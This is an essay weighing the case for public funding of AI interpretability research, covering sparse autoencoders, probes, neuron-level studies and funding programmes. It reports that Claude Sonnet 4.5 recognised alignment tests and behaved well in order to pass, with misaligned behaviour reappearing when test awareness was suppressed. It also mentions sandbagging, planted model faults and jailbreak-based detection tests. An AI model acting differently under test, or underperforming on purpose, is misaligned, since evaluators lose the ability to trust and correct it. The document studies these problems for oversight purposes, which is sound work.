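Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability in April 2025. He traces many of the risks of AI to developers' inability to see why a model does what it does. A company therefore can't rule out that its model will deceive people, but it is also hard to show that the danger is real. Nobody can catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, so some people find the arguments about deceptive AI compelling and others find them laughable. This uncertainty may be the best reason for a government to care about interpretability, because officials have to write rules for AI without knowing which side is right.

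Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan for AI models that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, and weak points that let users trick a model into breaking its rules. He would bet strongly on having it within 5 to 10 years, but fears this may be too late because AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

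Amodei's evidence is modest compared with his hopes for interpretability. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so the company had found perhaps 3 per cent. In a more practical test, Anthropic had one team plant a fault in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams knew the model had a fault, which a government evaluator wouldn't know, and Amodei doesn't claim that they needed the tools.

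Amodei's essay makes a better case for interpretability than for public spending on it. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wants export controls on chips to China, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. His recommendations do not include public research funding. Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he is not a neutral adviser on that point.

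Amodei's urgency is also a possible argument against funding the research. If very powerful systems are two years away, a method that needs ten will come too late, and the money would do more good spent on tools that already work. Amodei replies that every advance makes it a little easier to diagnose a model's problems. That is true only if a partial understanding is already useful, which researchers spent much of 2025 testing.

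### Do companies already do enough?

The White House and DARPA wanted public money to go to research that companies neglect, which no longer describes interpretability well. Every leading AI company now has a team trying to understand what its own models are doing, according to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Investors valued Goodfire, the interpretability company Tom McGrath co-founded, at $1.25 billion in February 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*). Amodei told competitors that Anthropic would use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions, and that rivals who didn't like this should invest more in it themselves.

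Companies also need the research for their own safety work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was becoming really hard and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Anthropic has little need for a government grant to pursue them.

But a company has much less reason to pay outsiders to check its claim that a model is honest, or to build tools for studying a competitor's models. A government has reason to fund both, because it has to compare systems from several companies and can't rely on each company's own claims. Public money can also fund research on models with published weights, so that anyone can repeat the work. The argument that interpretability is underfunded is therefore fairly good for independent checks and weak for discovery.

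Neither argument shows how much money is enough. VandeHei and Allen give no figure for company spending, and Amodei thought in 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind should both spend more.

### Can interpretability certify a military system?

The defence argument is that a commander needs some assurance before letting a machine act alone. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, said we can't tell which AI models, if any, should be allowed to operate military equipment autonomously. Amodei makes a similar point about finance and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do great harm and nobody can say how bad they might be.

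Getting such assurance from testing alone takes many tests. Suppose an air force wants to be 95 per cent sure that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. The air force would therefore need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. The result would still apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and only an engineer who understood the system could say much about how it would behave in other conditions.

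Nanda, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, says he doesn't see "a realistic world" in which researchers could give the "robust guarantees" some people want from interpretability. He is a founder of the field and leads a team in it, so his doubt counts for more than an outsider's.

Interpretability could still make a system safer without certifying it. If a system gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 uses, and a probe catches 99 of every 100 such answers, only 1 in 100,000 uses results in a dangerous answer that gets through. But a probe may do worse in the field than in the laboratory, and real failures are too rare to check it against. An agency could reasonably count a probe as extra protection or as supporting evidence alongside tests, but it should not accept a probe as a substitute for them. The White House's stated aim was only to make AI systems more predictable,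 and partial methods can help with that.

### Is reverse-engineering the wrong goal?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott object to mechanistic interpretability itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare large models with the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph that a person can hold in mind. If that were possible, they argue, the model would probably not need to be so large. They add that a short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

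This is a good argument against trying to explain everything a model does, but a much weaker one against asking narrower questions. An evaluator who suspects that a model is deliberately failing a cybersecurity test doesn't need to know how it writes poems. Her question has a yes-or-no answer, which may be easy to read from the model's activations even if no one understands the rest of the model.

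Hendrycks and Hiscott also support looking inside models, but they prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual neurons and circuits. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he has an interest in its success. DARPA lists representation engineering among the methods that AI Forge might fund, though under AI control. A government could therefore accept all their criticism and still fund research on model internals, but it would have to choose projects differently. They think mechanistic work has brought almost no returns, and they want funders to judge it by that record and scale it down.

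### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

The best evidence on that record comes from researchers who had hoped for a different result. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting, from a model's activations, that a user wants something harmful. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 model.

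To make the task hard, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are texts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, to some of the harmful requests. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking the model only to count the words. A detector that only noticed alarming words would fail on these. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks and disguises the detectors had never seen.

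An ordinary probe, which can use all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples, and one with about 20 features did well on prompts similar to those but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected probes limited to a few features to do better in new situations, because they would have less room to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

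Another experiment suggests why. The researchers trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals, and this probe also did significantly worse on new prompts. The autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the information that reveals harmful intent.

The autoencoders did help the team notice that two sets of prompts differed in trivial formatting, such as closing brackets, which a probe could have learned instead of harmful intent. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do this kind of checking about as well. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

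*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features and measured how many of those features they recovered. In the conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A low error in rebuilding the activations is therefore poor evidence that the features an autoencoder finds are real.

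Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The team referred readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for a fuller list of the method's problems. David Bau, who runs NDIF, and Joseph Bloom, who now leads UK AISI's Model Transparency team, both worked on that paper, so at least some people close to public programmes knew the method's faults early.

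Peng, Movva and colleagues offer the best defence of autoencoders in *Position*, arguing that they are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for and that the disappointing results mostly come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want. If they are right, an institute testing for sandbagging should start with probes, and one looking for unexpected problems in a new model should also use autoencoders.

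In December 2025 the same team explained a wider change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Completely reverse-engineering networks is no longer the team's main goal. The researchers now start from a safety problem, measure progress on a related task that they can already test, and try the simplest method first. They were less critical of the field than Hendrycks and Hiscott because they saw real partial progress, but near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach to them.

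Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's usual alignment tests had fallen to 0 per cent, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represents being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction, which the researchers had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

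This is the most persuasive evidence for public support, because the method corrected a test result that a government might have relied on. But Google DeepMind's team warns that such a change can have side effects, so the 8 per cent figure is only a rough guide.

### Are neural networks already clean?

Most researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents several unrelated concepts in the same neuron. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence, though he calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He co-authored *Zoom In*, which supplied some of that evidence, and now works at Goodfire, which sells this kind of research.

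Cammarata's best example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers cited it for years as a neuron that arbitrarily mixed unrelated things. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which cat faces and car fronts share. He also thinks neurons come to detect related things during training. One that began by detecting the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

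Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, but 99 to 100 per cent of that layer was easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design. In Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model with published weights, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these had one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 attempt on an older model, GPT-2 XL, had explained 1.7 per cent of 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With modern AI tools, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of them.

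The main worry is how generously someone decides that a neuron has one meaning, since the margin of error from a sample of 500 is only about 4 percentage points. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose, and some of the examples still look like mixtures to him. The blogger thezvi thought the work important, but pointed out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures in the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent aren't directly comparable.

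Evaluators can also know what each neuron does without knowing what the model will do. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. An evaluator could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan.

Three studies tested parts of the claim by the end of November. They measured different things, and the results are mixed:

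- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, with Cammarata as a co-author, found that few neurons matter at any one moment. The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarised the main figure: removing the weakest 92 per cent of activations made the model's prediction error only 2.9 per cent larger.
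- inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 family. But they have so many more neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model used about 20 times as many for each word or word fragment as the smallest.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, both of Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

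Shone and Dunlap's result supports Cammarata's view of single neurons, while the Gemma result suggests that the whole computation gets harder to follow as models grow. Neither result shows whether the method works on the companies' best models, because outside testers can't see those models' weights. Testingthewaters makes much the same point and adds that interpretability researchers originally wanted to anticipate surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might fail in those situations.

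Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that if interpretability succeeds, developers could weaken the parts of a model that produce cheating and monitor its internals as it works. He acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from that.

The dispute need not delay public funding. If Cammarata is right, much of the work is reading neurons with the help of AI agents, which universities can do on open models. If he is wrong, probes and steering still work as well as before. Either way, a funder would do well to pay for independent checks like the ones that followed his essay.

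### Explanations that only sound right

An official who can't judge the methods may accept a convincing explanation that is false. Even researchers, who are much harder to fool, have done this. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, often looked sensible. AI Frontiers describes a 2020 study in which researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values and found that the maps from some methods barely changed, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

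Language models have produced similar illusions. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in Google's BERT model, but the pattern disappeared when they used another set of texts. Google DeepMind researchers spent months identifying which parts of a model with 70 billion weights handled one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, their explanation worked less well. Shone and Dunlap give a newer example, a neuron that adds the name "John" in two unrelated cases, one about the Gospel writer and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of what activates that neuron doesn't mention John.

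The main precaution is to check whether an explanation correctly predicts what the system does, as DARPA asks of researchers in AI Forge. An agency can also run a contractor's method on a network with random weights, where it should produce no convincing explanation. The agency should also ask whether a simple probe works just as well, since that comparison exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders.

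Refusing to use interpretability would not remove the risk of false reassurance, because ordinary behavioural tests can also mislead, as they did when Anthropic reported a 0 per cent result for Sonnet 4.5.

### What has naming changed, and who pays?

AI Forge, a DARPA programme that universities can apply to, is the only funding that clearly followed from the Action Plan. DARPA doesn't seem to have announced an award by early November 2026, so the programme is very unlikely to have paid for any of the research on autoencoders, test awareness or neurons described here. Most of the new results came from companies and from researchers who used models with published weights.

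Private funding was available before AI Forge opened. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals for detecting and reducing deception in AI models by 26 May 2026, six days before DARPA published its challenges. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a listing with an AI-written summary. The smallest project in AI Forge's first round, at $1.5 million for 12 months, exceeded Schmidt's maximum. The British Alignment Project's first grants averaged at most £450,000, or about $580,000, which is within Schmidt's range.

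Schmidt's terms suit some of the research better. A team can take three years instead of one, and researchers in any country can apply. The call is also about deception, which the White House didn't mention in its passage on interpretability. But Schmidt described the scheme as a pilot, so researchers can't count on a second round.

Several other efforts in interpretability can't be credited to the plan either. Private investors funded Goodfire, and Anthropic had an interpretability team years before the White House named the subject a priority. NSF awarded the NDIF grant in 2024, and private donors paid for part of NSF's earlier safety programme. UK AISI announced its white-box team two weeks before the plan appeared. The plan may have encouraged later funders. Schmidt's listing doesn't mention it, but the listing is so short that this is only weak evidence against any influence.

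AI Forge's first awards will be a better test of what naming interpretability a priority has added. If the money goes to teams that NSF or Schmidt Sciences already support for the same work, the plan will have added less than the full amount awarded.
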